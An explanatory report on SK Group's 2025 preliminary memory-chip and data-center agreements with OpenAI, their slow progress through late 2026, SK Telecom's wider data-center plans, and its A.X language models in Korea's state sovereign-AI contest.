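# SK Group and OpenAI's 2025 agreements and SK Telecom's role in them

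## What SK and OpenAI signed on 1 October 2025

On 1 October 2025, SK Group, South Korea's second-largest conglomerate, and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, signed two preliminary documents in Seoul: a letter of intent (LOI) on memory chips and a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on a data center in southwestern Korea. The LOI involves SK hynix, which makes memory chips. The MOU involves SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile operator, which also builds and runs data centers. They are two of SK Group's 198 companies. Chey Tae-won chairs the group and both companies, but the two businesses are separate and have separate customers, and progress on one document does not imply progress on the other.

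Both papers belong to Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building the data centers where it trains and runs its models. OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, together with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. The announced plan was to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of capacity. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and the industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw.) By September, OpenAI (2025) counted nearly 7 gigawatts, most of it planned but not yet built. TelecomTV's *Stargate lands in South Korea* lists versions of the programme in the United Arab Emirates in May, Norway in July and the United Kingdom in September. Korea was next. Unlike those countries, it is home to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which together make most of the world's memory chips.

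A letter of intent records what the parties mean to agree later, and a memorandum of understanding sets out cooperation they are planning. Companies sign these documents when they want to announce a plan before they have worked out prices and quantities. Neither usually obliges anyone to buy, sell or build anything, but a court would look at the wording and not just the label, and both often contain a few binding clauses, typically on confidentiality or exclusive talks. It is not known whether the SK documents contain any, because neither SK nor OpenAI appears to have published the text of either one, and the public knows only what the companies chose to announce.

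### The two papers as the companies describe them

According to SK Group (2025), SK hynix signed the letter of intent to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside AI processors, for Stargate data centers around the world. SK hynix is to set up production that can promptly meet OpenAI's demand, which SK puts at up to 900,000 wafers a month. It will also support OpenAI's strategy for procuring graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. SK says the two companies will settle specific volumes and arrangements in further discussions. Without a volume or a price, there is little to enforce as a supply agreement, and SK mentions no commitment by OpenAI to buy or prepay.

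SK also did not specify who the buyer would be. HBM goes into the same package as the processor, so the chip designer, such as Nvidia, normally orders it, not the company that runs the data center. OpenAI is developing its own AI chips with the American designer Broadcom, which could give it a more direct say in memory purchases. "Supplying OpenAI" might therefore mean memory that OpenAI buys itself or memory that reaches it inside other companies' products.

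According to SK, the memorandum covers three things. SK Telecom and OpenAI will collaborate on building an AI data center in the southwest as part of "Stargate Korea", jointly develop new computing and data center technology, and look for ways to use AI in services for consumers and businesses. In its announcement, SK did not name a town, give a capacity, cost or opening date, or say who would own the building or the chips in it.

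OpenAI described the same plan more cautiously than SK. In its summary, SK describes collaboration on the "development, construction and operation" of the center. OpenAI (2025), in a statement the same day, described a partnership with SK Telecom "to explore building an AI data center in Korea". Some of the Korean press went further than SK. Asia Business Daily's *SK Forms Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI... SK Hynix to Supply HBM* reported that SK Telecom would jointly construct a data center dedicated to OpenAI. These accounts can all refer to one document, since companies may explore a project that they hope to build and operate. But "explore" is the better description of a memorandum with no announced site, owner or budget.

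OpenAI also wrote that Samsung and SK will "look to deploy" ChatGPT Enterprise, the chatbot's version for companies, and its programming interface (API), which lets companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. SK left this out of its own statement. The clause makes SK a possible customer as well as a supplier and a building partner. It is as noncommittal as the rest, since OpenAI gave no number of users, price or date, and did not name the SK companies it had in mind.

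OpenAI also signed a memorandum that day with Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT on possible data center sites outside the Seoul region. Samsung (2025) announced that four of its companies had signed a letter of intent with OpenAI as well: Samsung Electronics on memory, Samsung SDS on data centers and reselling ChatGPT Enterprise, and Samsung C&T and Samsung Heavy Industries on floating data centers.

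### What the 900,000 wafers are

A wafer is a disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips. "Wafer starts per month" counts the wafers that enter production each month, not the finished chips that come out some months later. OpenAI, SK and Samsung all published the number 900,000 on 1 October, but they did not all use it to describe the same thing.

OpenAI says Samsung Electronics and SK hynix together plan to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Samsung describes that figure as a projection of OpenAI's demand for memory of all kinds, which may reach "up to" that level and which Samsung will help meet. SK also describes it as OpenAI's demand, but specifically for HBM.

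Judging how large the number is requires distinguishing DRAM from HBM. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, phones and servers. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share offering, defines HBM as memory that vertically interconnects several DRAM chips to move data faster. HBM is therefore made from DRAM wafers, but it uses less than half of them. A wafer used for HBM also yields less memory than one used for ordinary DRAM, because the connections between the layers take up room and a fault in one layer can spoil the stack.

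Over a year, 900,000 wafers a month comes to 10.8 million. SK wrote that the monthly figure is more than double the HBM capacity of the whole industry at the time, which implies that all HBM makers together could process fewer than 450,000 wafers a month. Financial News' *Samsung and SK, Korea's Top Two Conglomerates, Become Twin Engines of Global* (2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that SK hynix alone produced about 400,000 wafers a month of DRAM, including HBM. The 900,000 figure is 2.25 times that estimate. This multiple is not comparable with SK's, which counts only HBM but includes every maker.

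Chey made a third comparison at the meeting with President Lee Jae-myung that afternoon, likening OpenAI's request to asking a single company to handle half of the world's memory chip supply. He was speaking loosely, but if 900,000 wafers were half, the world total would be about 1.8 million a month. So 900,000 wafers is roughly half of all DRAM or more than twice all HBM.

OpenAI described the 900,000-wafer figure as a level of DRAM production that Samsung and SK hynix would work towards together, and set no year for reaching it. That level is enormous, but the description is coherent and leaves room for the ordinary server memory that a data center also needs. The figure makes little sense as an HBM order to SK hynix, which would have had to turn its entire DRAM output over to HBM for one customer and then more than double it. Much of the coverage still treated it as HBM. Asia Business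 Daily wrote of "900,000 HBM wafers" in a subheading, and Financial News used the same unit in its text. Samsung and SK hynix were describing the same demand, so adding their figures to get 1.8 million would count it twice.

### The memory side in late 2026

As of early December 2026, neither SK hynix nor OpenAI had announced a firm supply contract with the other. Thirteen months after the signing, Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, called the 900,000 wafers a production target and "not a binding order". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had lunch with Chey and executives of SK hynix and SK Telecom in Seoul on 31 October. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung to try and secure more*, published six days later, found no new memory deal from that trip.

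Over those thirteen months, however, the market moved against buyers. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that SK hynix's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 passed 100 trillion won (about $75 billion), more than four times the figure a year earlier. The company kept 80% of that revenue as operating profit. Kim Ki-tae, who heads HBM sales at SK hynix, told analysts that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Samsung had already sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that the average selling price of HBM will rise 121% in 2027, though part of that rise comes from a shift to HBM4, a newer and more expensive generation.

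SK hynix also said that its production through 2029 was "effectively accounted for". Jie explains that this total combines firm contracts with volumes still under negotiation. The firm contracts are long-term agreements with 14 customers and cover more than half of total capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to 권 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, a report on the company's October earnings call.

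Those 14 agreements give an idea of what a letter of intent leaves out. They normally run for five years. The price follows the market within a range that SK hynix negotiates with each customer, and customers put down deposits so that their purchasing plans turn into actual orders and shipments. Memory makers have long wanted this security because they spend billions on factories and customers then cancel when prices fall. The Korea Times (2026) reported in May that Samsung described its newest long-term agreements as "binding", in contrast to its earlier ones. If earlier signed agreements were not binding, a letter with no agreed volume gives OpenAI little to rely on in a shortage.

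OpenAI may be one of the 14, since SK hynix said only that they include large cloud companies and named none of them. Where SK has named the other party to an agreement, it is not OpenAI. At a summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026, which Altman attended, Korean and American companies concluded six agreements. The science ministry's list, reproduced by 서 (2026) in *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력*, includes memory sales by SK hynix to Nvidia and to Microsoft. OpenAI is not a party to any of the six. Chey met Altman that day, and 박 (2026), in *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력*, reports that they discussed cooperation on memory and infrastructure.

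It is unclear how much firmer the July agreements are. The Korean government valued SK's share at $750 billion over five years. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, called the cooperation a kind of long-term purchase contract and said Korean companies had secured firm advance orders, according to 송 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)*. But according to 박, the document between SK and Nvidia, worth more than $500 billion of that sum, was itself a letter of intent. Still, it has a sum attached, and Nvidia says its memory agreement with SK hynix secures it a stable supply. SK and OpenAI have announced nothing comparable about theirs.

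Some of this memory will probably reach OpenAI anyway. Oracle began installing Nvidia systems at Stargate's main site in Abilene, Texas, in June 2025, and those systems contain HBM that Nvidia has bought. Samsung's July agreement to supply memory is with Broadcom, OpenAI's partner in chip design. OpenAI can therefore benefit from contracts it did not sign, but it then depends on how Nvidia and Broadcom divide their chips among their customers.

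OpenAI has few alternatives. TechRadar cites TrendForce data that put Samsung and SK hynix's combined share of DRAM revenue at about 64% in the second quarter of 2026, and a Counterpoint estimate that puts their share of HBM revenue at 83%. On a podcast released shortly before the October visit, Altman described a "very supply-constrained environment" and predicted that each memory maker would generate about $100 billion of free cash flow in a year. In October 2025 SK could present OpenAI's demand as a win for SK hynix, but a year later SK hynix was choosing among customers. In its prospectus, SK hynix warns investors that having to ration supply may damage its relations with customers and bring political and legal scrutiny.

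New factories will ease the shortage only slowly, and SK hynix was already building them before the letter of intent. It opened the cleanroom of its M15X plant in Cheongju in the same month as the signing and began processing wafers there in early 2026. Construction of its first factory at Yongin, south of Seoul, started in February 2025, and SK hynix expects to open the first cleanroom there in the first quarter of 2027.

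## The data center planned with SK Telecom

As of early December 2026, fourteen months after the signing, SK Telecom and OpenAI had not announced a site, budget or construction contract for the data center in southwestern Korea, and there were no reports that construction had started. *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?* (김, 2026), a 10 November survey of foreign companies' data center projects in Korea, describes OpenAI as still in talks with SK and Samsung.

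### What the plan consists of

SK Telecom would build and operate the center, and OpenAI would use it. If the center is dedicated to OpenAI, as the Korean press has reported, SK Telecom would have only one customer for it and good reason to want a long contract before spending much.

It is less clear who would own the data center. Reuters' *Minister* (2026) cites the Korean government as saying that OpenAI planned to build two centers through joint ventures with Korean companies, one with SK Telecom. The other is a Samsung project, reportedly in Pohang on the southeast coast. In a joint venture, OpenAI would contribute part of the capital and share any losses, while a tenant would only owe rent. Neither SK Telecom nor OpenAI has announced forming such a company or how they would split the shares.

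Reports also differ on the size. Reuters gives the two centers "an initial capacity of 20 megawatts", which could mean 20 megawatts each or in total. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*, published online the same day, gives 20 megawatts for each.

A rough calculation favours the larger figure of 20 megawatts over 10. SK Telecom is building a center in Ulsan, also on the southeast coast, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It is planned to have 60,000 GPUs on about 100 megawatts, or 600 per megawatt. At that ratio, 20 megawatts would power about 12,000 GPUs, and 10 megawatts about 6,000. Asiae's *'OpenAI-SK Joint Data Center'... Will Haenam or Jangseong Emerge as the Winner?*, from April 2026, puts the OpenAI center at 10,000 GPUs, which is closer to 12,000. The ratio is only a guide, because newer GPUs tend to draw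 more power, but the state's AI computing center in the southwest has a similar one. It is due to have 50,000 GPUs on 80 megawatts by 2030, or 625 per megawatt, according to 한 (2026), in *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 'AI 수도' 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*.

On either reading, the center is small by OpenAI's standards. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data center in Ohio, with 500 times the capacity of a 20-megawatt center, from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 엔비디아 지원에 10GW 오하이오 데이터센터 임대*).

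Regional policy was a major reason for choosing the southwest. The Korean government wants new data centers outside the Seoul region, and OpenAI's memorandum with the science ministry also concerns sites outside that region. In June 2026 the government announced a programme with SK, the conglomerate GS and the internet company Naver. Its first stage is 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centers outside the Seoul region by 2029, according to 박 (2026), in *[대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트] 정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차*.

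Solaseado, a development in Haenam County in South Jeolla Province, in the country's far southwest, also has abundant solar power, a 98-megawatt power facility, plenty of cooling water and large, inexpensive plots, according to Asiae's April report. A data center there would still need a solid grid connection, because it would run around the clock and solar panels produce nothing at night. The rival site in the province, High-tech District 3 in Jangseong County, is closer to Seoul and borders the city of Gwangju, which would make it easier to get staff to move there.

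### The talks since October 2025

The provincial government treated the memorandum as a decision to build the data center. On 2 October 2025, the day after the signing, Governor Kim Young-rok called it "the most remarkable achievement in the thousand-year history of Jeolla Province", according to Asiae's *Jeollanam-do Welcomes Joint Establishment of OpenAI-SK Data Center*. The province promised better housing, transport and health care, and an international school for the families of foreign specialists.

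A month later the governor met Chey at SK's AI conference in Seoul and offered a task force to speed up the paperwork and a support office in the capital, as Asiae's *Governor Kim Youngrok and SK Chairman Chey Taewon Discuss Direction* reported. Chey's side replied that it would review the details with OpenAI. On 22 December the governor met Jeong Seok-geun, who heads SK Telecom's AI business. They agreed to hold regular working-level talks, and the province offered help with electricity, land and permits, according to Asiae's *Jeonnam Province and SK Group Lay Blueprint for Global AI Data Center*. Neither article mentions anyone from OpenAI attending.

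On 11 February 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary hearing that OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom were preparing to start construction in March. But SK Telecom told Reuters that it was in talks with OpenAI and still reviewing when to start, and an OpenAI official told Asiae that the groundbreaking was under discussion and its timing was difficult to confirm. An official at Bae's ministry said that the project was "only at the first step" and that the ministry was not yet giving it any concrete administrative support.

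The March date was never realistic because the partners had not agreed on a site. On 4 March, people at SK and in the industry said that SK had proposed several locations to OpenAI, with Jangseong as the favourite, and was waiting for OpenAI's opinion. 박 (2026), in *[단독] SK-오픈AI 합작 데이터센터 부지 '광주 첨단지구' 유력*, who first reported the story, gives SK's reasons as the district's infrastructure, a local government keen to have the center, and Haenam already getting the state's computing center. Asiae reported that SK was still deciding between the two counties in mid-April.

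Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI's Korean office, gave the fullest explanation for the delay on 9 September, at a press conference for the office's first anniversary. He said that Stargate Korea was taking longer than expected because OpenAI's technology had developed so fast that the data center it needs now is somewhat different from the one it had in mind in October 2025, and the partners were having to adjust. He said it was a little early to announce anything, but talks were continuing and he hoped to have good news soon. 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]*, printed his answers in full.

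Altman flew to Seoul on 30 October with several executives, including OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho. Neither side disclosed what Altman and the SK leaders discussed at lunch the next day, according to 권 (2026), *최태원 SK 회장, 샘 올트먼과 오찬…AI 협력 확대 주목*. The visit produced no investment figure or date for starting work. In early November Jangseong was still only the leading candidate site, as it had been in March, according to 김 (2026), *알트먼 CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…스타게이트 협력 강화 '기대'*.

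### Why it is late

Kim Kyung-hoon did not say what had changed in OpenAI's needs, but scale is a reasonable guess. Jeong said in August that the point of an AI data center is to gather as many GPUs as possible in one place, because they are far more useful together (서, 2026, *SKT "AI 경쟁은 인프라 경쟁..2~3년이 골든타임*). If OpenAI now wants hundreds of megawatts in Korea, a plot and grid connection chosen for 20 megawatts may not be enough. Kim Kyung-hoon also named SK Hyper as an important partner, alongside SK Telecom and SK hynix. SK Telecom set up that subsidiary only in July 2026, to develop gigawatt-scale centers. Its inclusion is consistent with the project having grown, but is weak evidence for it.

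OpenAI's need for a small data center of its own in the southwest could also have become less urgent, because it may be able to rent capacity from Korean companies that already have it. At the same press conference, Kim Kyung-hoon said OpenAI was talking to several Korean infrastructure companies about "inference residency", meaning that computers in Korea would run its models for customers who want their requests processed there.

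Financing probably matters too, but more because of its terms than the total amount. SK puts the cost of the Ulsan center at about 7 trillion won ($5.2 billion), according to *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (Lee, 2026). At the same cost per megawatt, a 20-megawatt center would cost about 1.4 trillion won, or roughly $1 billion. A company that can take on a 10-gigawatt lease, even with Nvidia's backing, could presumably fund its share of that.

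However, someone still has to commit first. SK Telecom's finance chief, Park Jong-seok, told analysts on 4 November that long-term customer contracts are an important basis for raising outside money for data centers 안 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] SKT "AIDC 2029년 가동 목표⋯5G SA는 12월 상용화*. He was talking about the business in general, but the point applies even more to a center with one customer. OpenAI can hardly sign a long contract while it is still working out what kind of center it wants.

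The joint venture may itself be a problem. The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026), citing the American technology news site The Information, reports that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle could not agree on how to divide the work on Stargate in the United States. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders doubted that it could repay its debts. It settled for separate deals in which SoftBank and Oracle own the buildings and OpenAI controls the design. Owning part of a center in Korea would go against that change, and OpenAI and SK Telecom may be revising the joint venture, though neither has said so.

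Stargate's other problems in the United States explain less of the delay. SoftBank and Oracle have no announced role in the Korean center, so their quarrel with OpenAI could not have directly held it up. Jie describes Altman as arriving in Seoul under pressure to raise billions for infrastructure while investors demand clearer returns. That pressure would be a reason to put larger projects ahead of a small foreign one, though the Ohio lease suggests that OpenAI is still building.

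A shortage of power or land is the weakest explanation for the delay in a center of this size, because other developers started work in both candidate counties while SK and OpenAI were still choosing between them. The state's computing center broke ground in Haenam on 3 August 2026. It will start with 40 megawatts, twice the capacity planned for OpenAI, and later double. The government had chosen a consortium led by Samsung SDS as preferred bidder in October 2025, the same month that SK and OpenAI signed their memorandum, and 한 reports that the county dealt with the permits within a month. In Jangseong, the Pine Data Center broke ground in April.

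Power would constrain a larger data center, including OpenAI's if the project has grown. In November, SK Telecom signed an agreement with the equipment maker Hyosung Heavy Industries that includes a stable supply of parts for 345-kilovolt substations, the kind that large AI centers need, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres*. For the 20-megawatt version of OpenAI's project, the evidence suggests that OpenAI has not settled what it wants from a Korean site.

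### What SK Telecom is building with others

SK Telecom's Ulsan center is under construction, and Lee reports that it should open in the second half of 2027. SK Telecom's other data center projects with foreign technology companies are not known to have reached construction.

The Ulsan expansion is at an earlier stage. Chey said in September that a further 900 megawatts, which would bring the site to 1 gigawatt, was "almost there" and that SK could announce it soon (김, 2026, *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능*). Park said in November that SK Hyper had a building permit for part of the capacity and was negotiating terms with three or four global operators. Park did not name them, but OpenAI could be among them. SK Hyper aims to sign up enough demand for the first phase by mid-2027 and to open in stages from the second half of 2029. It is also looking for land and customers outside Ulsan.

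SK Telecom has divided this work between two new companies. SK Horizon runs its existing data centers and is building about 180 megawatts of new capacity in Ulsan and Seoul, including the AWS center, as 안 (2026), in *SKT 3Q 영업익 5523억·1040% ↑⋯"통신·AI 두 축으로 회복과 성장" [종합]*, reported. SK Hyper looks for sites and customers for the gigawatt-scale projects and is to build their substations and power lines. Park told analysts that SK Horizon has already secured much of its commercial contracts and financing, while SK Hyper still has to sign contracts and raise money.

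The largest of these plans, which SK Telecom (2026) announced on 5 July, is for up to 15 gigawatts across Korea. The company plans to start up the first 5 gigawatts in stages from 2029 and hopes to reach all 15 by 2035. Chey put the cost at about 1,000 trillion won (고, 2026). The cost per megawatt is close to Ulsan's, so the estimate is at least consistent with the planned capacity.

SK Telecom has committed far less money to SK Hyper. Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out* reports that its board approved 750 billion won through 2030, less than a thousandth of Chey's total. At Ulsan's cost per megawatt, that would pay for about 11 megawatts. It can cover land and preparation, but customers, partners and lenders would have to supply nearly all the rest. SK Telecom may also sell some of its shares in Anthropic, the American company that makes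 the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Park said any decision would take the company's investment needs into account. Jeong has defended the 15-gigawatt target as unfamiliar but not fanciful. Chey sounded less sure at a forum in Ulsan in September, where he worried about huge investments that bring little return.

SK's letter of intent with Nvidia, from the San Francisco summit in July, covers memory and up to 2 gigawatts of "AI factories", Nvidia's name for data centers built for AI work. The two companies had said in June that the first would open in 2027 (서, 2026, *SKT, 엔비디아와 글로벌 AI 인프라 구축…'풀스택 AI 인프라' 구축*). SK Hyper's own centers will not open before late 2029, so the first factory would presumably have to go into space that SK Telecom already has or is building.

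SK Telecom also signed a preliminary agreement with Anthropic in San Francisco for a gigawatt-class data center in Korea. 박's report from the summit calls it a memorandum of understanding in the text and a letter of intent in a photo caption. Either way, it is no firmer than OpenAI's memorandum, though the planned center is about fifty times as large. SK Telecom also agreed to expand its work with AWS.

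The southwest comes later in SK Telecom's own programme. Its chief executive, Jung Jae-hun, said in July that the company would start with 1 gigawatt in Ulsan and more than 2 gigawatts across the southeast, at a cost of about 140 trillion won, including foreign capital. Expansion to the rest of the country would follow after 2029, according to 서 (2026), *정재헌 SKT 대표 "영남권에 2GW 이상 AIDC 구축…140조원 투자*.

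## SK Telecom's own A.X models and the state project

SK Telecom also trains its own large language models, called A.X. Since August 2025 it has done so as part of the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, an elimination contest that the Ministry of Science and ICT runs to develop Korean models. Koreans call the project Dokpamo for short. "Sovereign AI" usually means a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular uses.

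### How the contest works

In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI (the AI arm of a games company) and the start-up Upstage. The state helps them with GPUs and training data. Every team produces a new model each round, and the ministry then drops the weakest until two teams remain. In July 2026 the ministry still planned to name the final two at the end of the year, according to 서 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 독파모 2차 나선 SKT 'A.X K2'…성능 향상 비결은 데이터 '옥석 가리기'*. By 18 August the date had moved to early 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*.

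In the second round, a model could earn 100 points: 40 from benchmarks, 35 from experts and 25 from users (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and 15 from a Korean government agency's tests of mathematics, Korean, safety and other skills. Ten outside experts judged each team's technology, results and likely contribution to the economy. The heads of 49 AI start-ups awarded 15 of the user points, and 185 members of the public awarded the other 10.

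The experts also checked whether each model met a minimum standard of independence. A team that fails this check is eliminated, as Naver Cloud was in the first round in January 2026, despite a score high enough to advance. Its model read images through a vision encoder, a component that turns a picture into numbers a language model can work with. Naver had taken that encoder, already trained, from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver argued that the encoder was replaceable and that the core of the model was its own. The ministry answered that teams may use open-source technology but must train the weights, the numbers a model learns, themselves from scratch.

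NC AI was eliminated at the same time because of its score. That left the ministry with three teams, one fewer than it had planned, so it recruited Motif Technologies, a small start-up, for the second round.

A team may copy a published design but may not use a component that someone else has trained. SK Telecom's models show how much this narrow rule allows.

### A.X K1 and A.X K2

SK Telecom's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* lists the consortium's eight members: SK Telecom, the games company Krafton, the vehicle software company 42dot, the AI chip designer Rebellions, the AI search company Liner, the data company SelectStar, Seoul National University and the technology university KAIST. More than 20 other organisations, including SK hynix, are expected to use the models.

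The team built its first-round model, A.X K1, in about four months with state funding. It has 519 billion parameters (weights), and the second-round model, A.X K2, has 688 billion. Both use about 33 billion at each step, which affects the cost of running them more than the total does.

The difference between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. Most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A.X K1 has 192 experts in each of these layers and A.X K2 has 256. In both models, the router picks eight, and one more always runs. A.X K2 uses less than 5% of its parameters for each token, so it can store more knowledge than its predecessor with about the same amount of calculation. All 688 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different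 experts. A large company or ministry can afford the hardware for this. The model needs eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, or four for a compressed version that SK Telecom released in August, according to 서 (2026), in *SKT, 'A.X K2' 경량화 모델 무료 배포…"AI 생태계 활성화 기여 목적*.

A.X K2 is larger than A.X K1 but took less training. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom planned to train A.X K1 on 1,024 Nvidia H200 GPUs for 75 days, later raised the number of GPUs to 1,536, and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that A.X K2 used 512 B200s for about 70 days and 8.2 trillion tokens before the final tuning. The GPU counts are not directly comparable because the B200 is a faster chip, but with equal active parameters, 18% fewer tokens means roughly 18% less computation. SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens available for A.X K2, more than it had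 time to use. It scored documents for educational value and difficulty, kept about half, and saved the hardest material for the later stages.

A.X K2 is clearly better than A.X K1, but by less than SK Telecom claimed. The company announced an average gain of 32.2 percentage points across 14 benchmarks, and the Korean press repeated the figure. In the model card, the description SK Telecom published with the model, the scores on 14 benchmarks average 56.6 for K1 and 74.8 for K2. That is a gain of 18.2 percentage points, or 32.2%, so the company seems to have labelled a relative increase as percentage points. The same mistake would explain its claim of an 83.9-point gain in long-context and agent tests. The card has scores for both models on two such tests, which rose by 40 and 12 points, and their relative gains average 83.9%.

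SK Telecom released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. The weights are open, but the company keeps its own Korean training data private.

The licence also lets an organisation run the model on its own machines with no outside connection, and SK Telecom relies on this for much of its sales effort. According to 안 (2026), in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨*, SK Telecom has given the defence ministry three compressed versions of A.X K1 for use across the armed forces and is working on supplying A.X K2 too. SK hynix uses a smaller version to draft documents. At the steelmaker KG Steel, SK Telecom is testing an agent that learns from past defects on the production line and advises workers when a new one appears.

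### What still comes from abroad

SK Telecom describes both models as "trained from scratch", meaning that it started with random weights and set them through its own training. The term does not cover the origin of the chips, data or design, and much of all three is foreign in A.X K2.

The training chips are Nvidia's. In August 2025, SK Telecom opened Haein, a cluster of more than 1,000 B200 GPUs, partly to supply the state project. A.X K2's training run would have taken up about half of the cluster, but that doesn't prove the company trained the model there. Rebellions, the chip designer in the consortium, makes processors for running models rather than for training one this size.

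Nvidia also supplied much of the data. The largest source of English web text was Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, and most of the code came from another Nvidia dataset. Nvidia had said in October 2025 that it would support the project's teams with its training software and open datasets. In the first and longest stage of training, 72.7% of the planned mix was English and 15.4% Korean. SK Telecom collected the Korean web text itself, about 1.37 trillion tokens, and a foreign company would probably find this part of the data hardest to match. SK Telecom also generated artificial training text with its own models and with "stronger open-source models", so A.X K2 was trained partly on the output of other developers' systems.

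The design draws mostly on work by Chinese laboratories. A.X K2 uses DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. For long texts it adds another DeepSeek technique, in which a small "indexer" picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions, or 1.6% of a text of 128,000 tokens. The model's dimensions also closely follow those of DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers, the same width, and 256 experts, of which eight are chosen at a time. SK Telecom calls the resulting attention system proprietary, though its engineers credit the main components to others. The company combined these components itself and developed a more efficient way to train the indexer, which left scores on a long-text benchmark practically unchanged (62.80 before and 62.99 after).

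One of those components, a gate that filters the output of attention, came from researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team. SK Telecom used their published idea but trained its own weights, and it advanced. Naver was disqualified after using weights that Qwen had trained. Copying published ideas is normal in AI research, and a rule against it would probably have excluded every contestant. But passing the check shows only that a team can train a large model itself.

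The main A.X K2 model handles only text, although SK Telecom had said in January that it would begin adding image understanding in the second round. The company instead put image understanding into a separate 21-billion-parameter model and published a vision encoder under its own name. Naver had lost its place in the state project over this kind of component.

### The second round

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage would go on and that Motif was out, "despite its strong showing on global benchmarks", as Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, put it. At first the ministry withheld the full scores. Motif asked for them, the other teams agreed, and the ministry published them on 27 August. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the figures:

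| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

SK Telecom came first overall but only third on benchmarks. It did best on the Korean agency's tests, with 13.4 of 15 points, and with the start-up heads, who gave it 11.6 of 15. The teams scored similarly on the agency's tests, where Motif got 12.7. SK Telecom earned about 8.8 of 25 points on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 11.9 for Motif.

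The published scores suggest that the 25 user points decided which team went out. Without them, Upstage would have had 51.8, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, and LG would have gone out instead of Motif. More than half of Motif's deficit to LG among users came from the 49 start-up heads. Without the expert scores, Motif would still have gone out. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who announced the result, however, said it was hard to call any one part decisive because the gaps were so small. He also said that the public's 10 points did not affect the outcome, which fits the figures.

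There is a reasonable case for giving users' judgments so much weight. The government wants models that companies and ministries will adopt, and a high benchmark score can come from tuning a model to the test. When suspicions of such tuning arose during the round, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. But users may be judging the interface and attached tools as much as the model itself. SK Telecom's 0.7-point lead over Upstage is too small to show much about which model is better.

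### How far behind A.X K2 is

For the project, Artificial Analysis tested all four models in August on version 4.1.1 of its index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science, factual accuracy and other skills. Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 35 and LG's 31. Motif, a small start-up that had joined half a year late, was 12 points ahead of SK Telecom. Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions, so these scores cannot be fairly compared with frontier models' scores on other versions.

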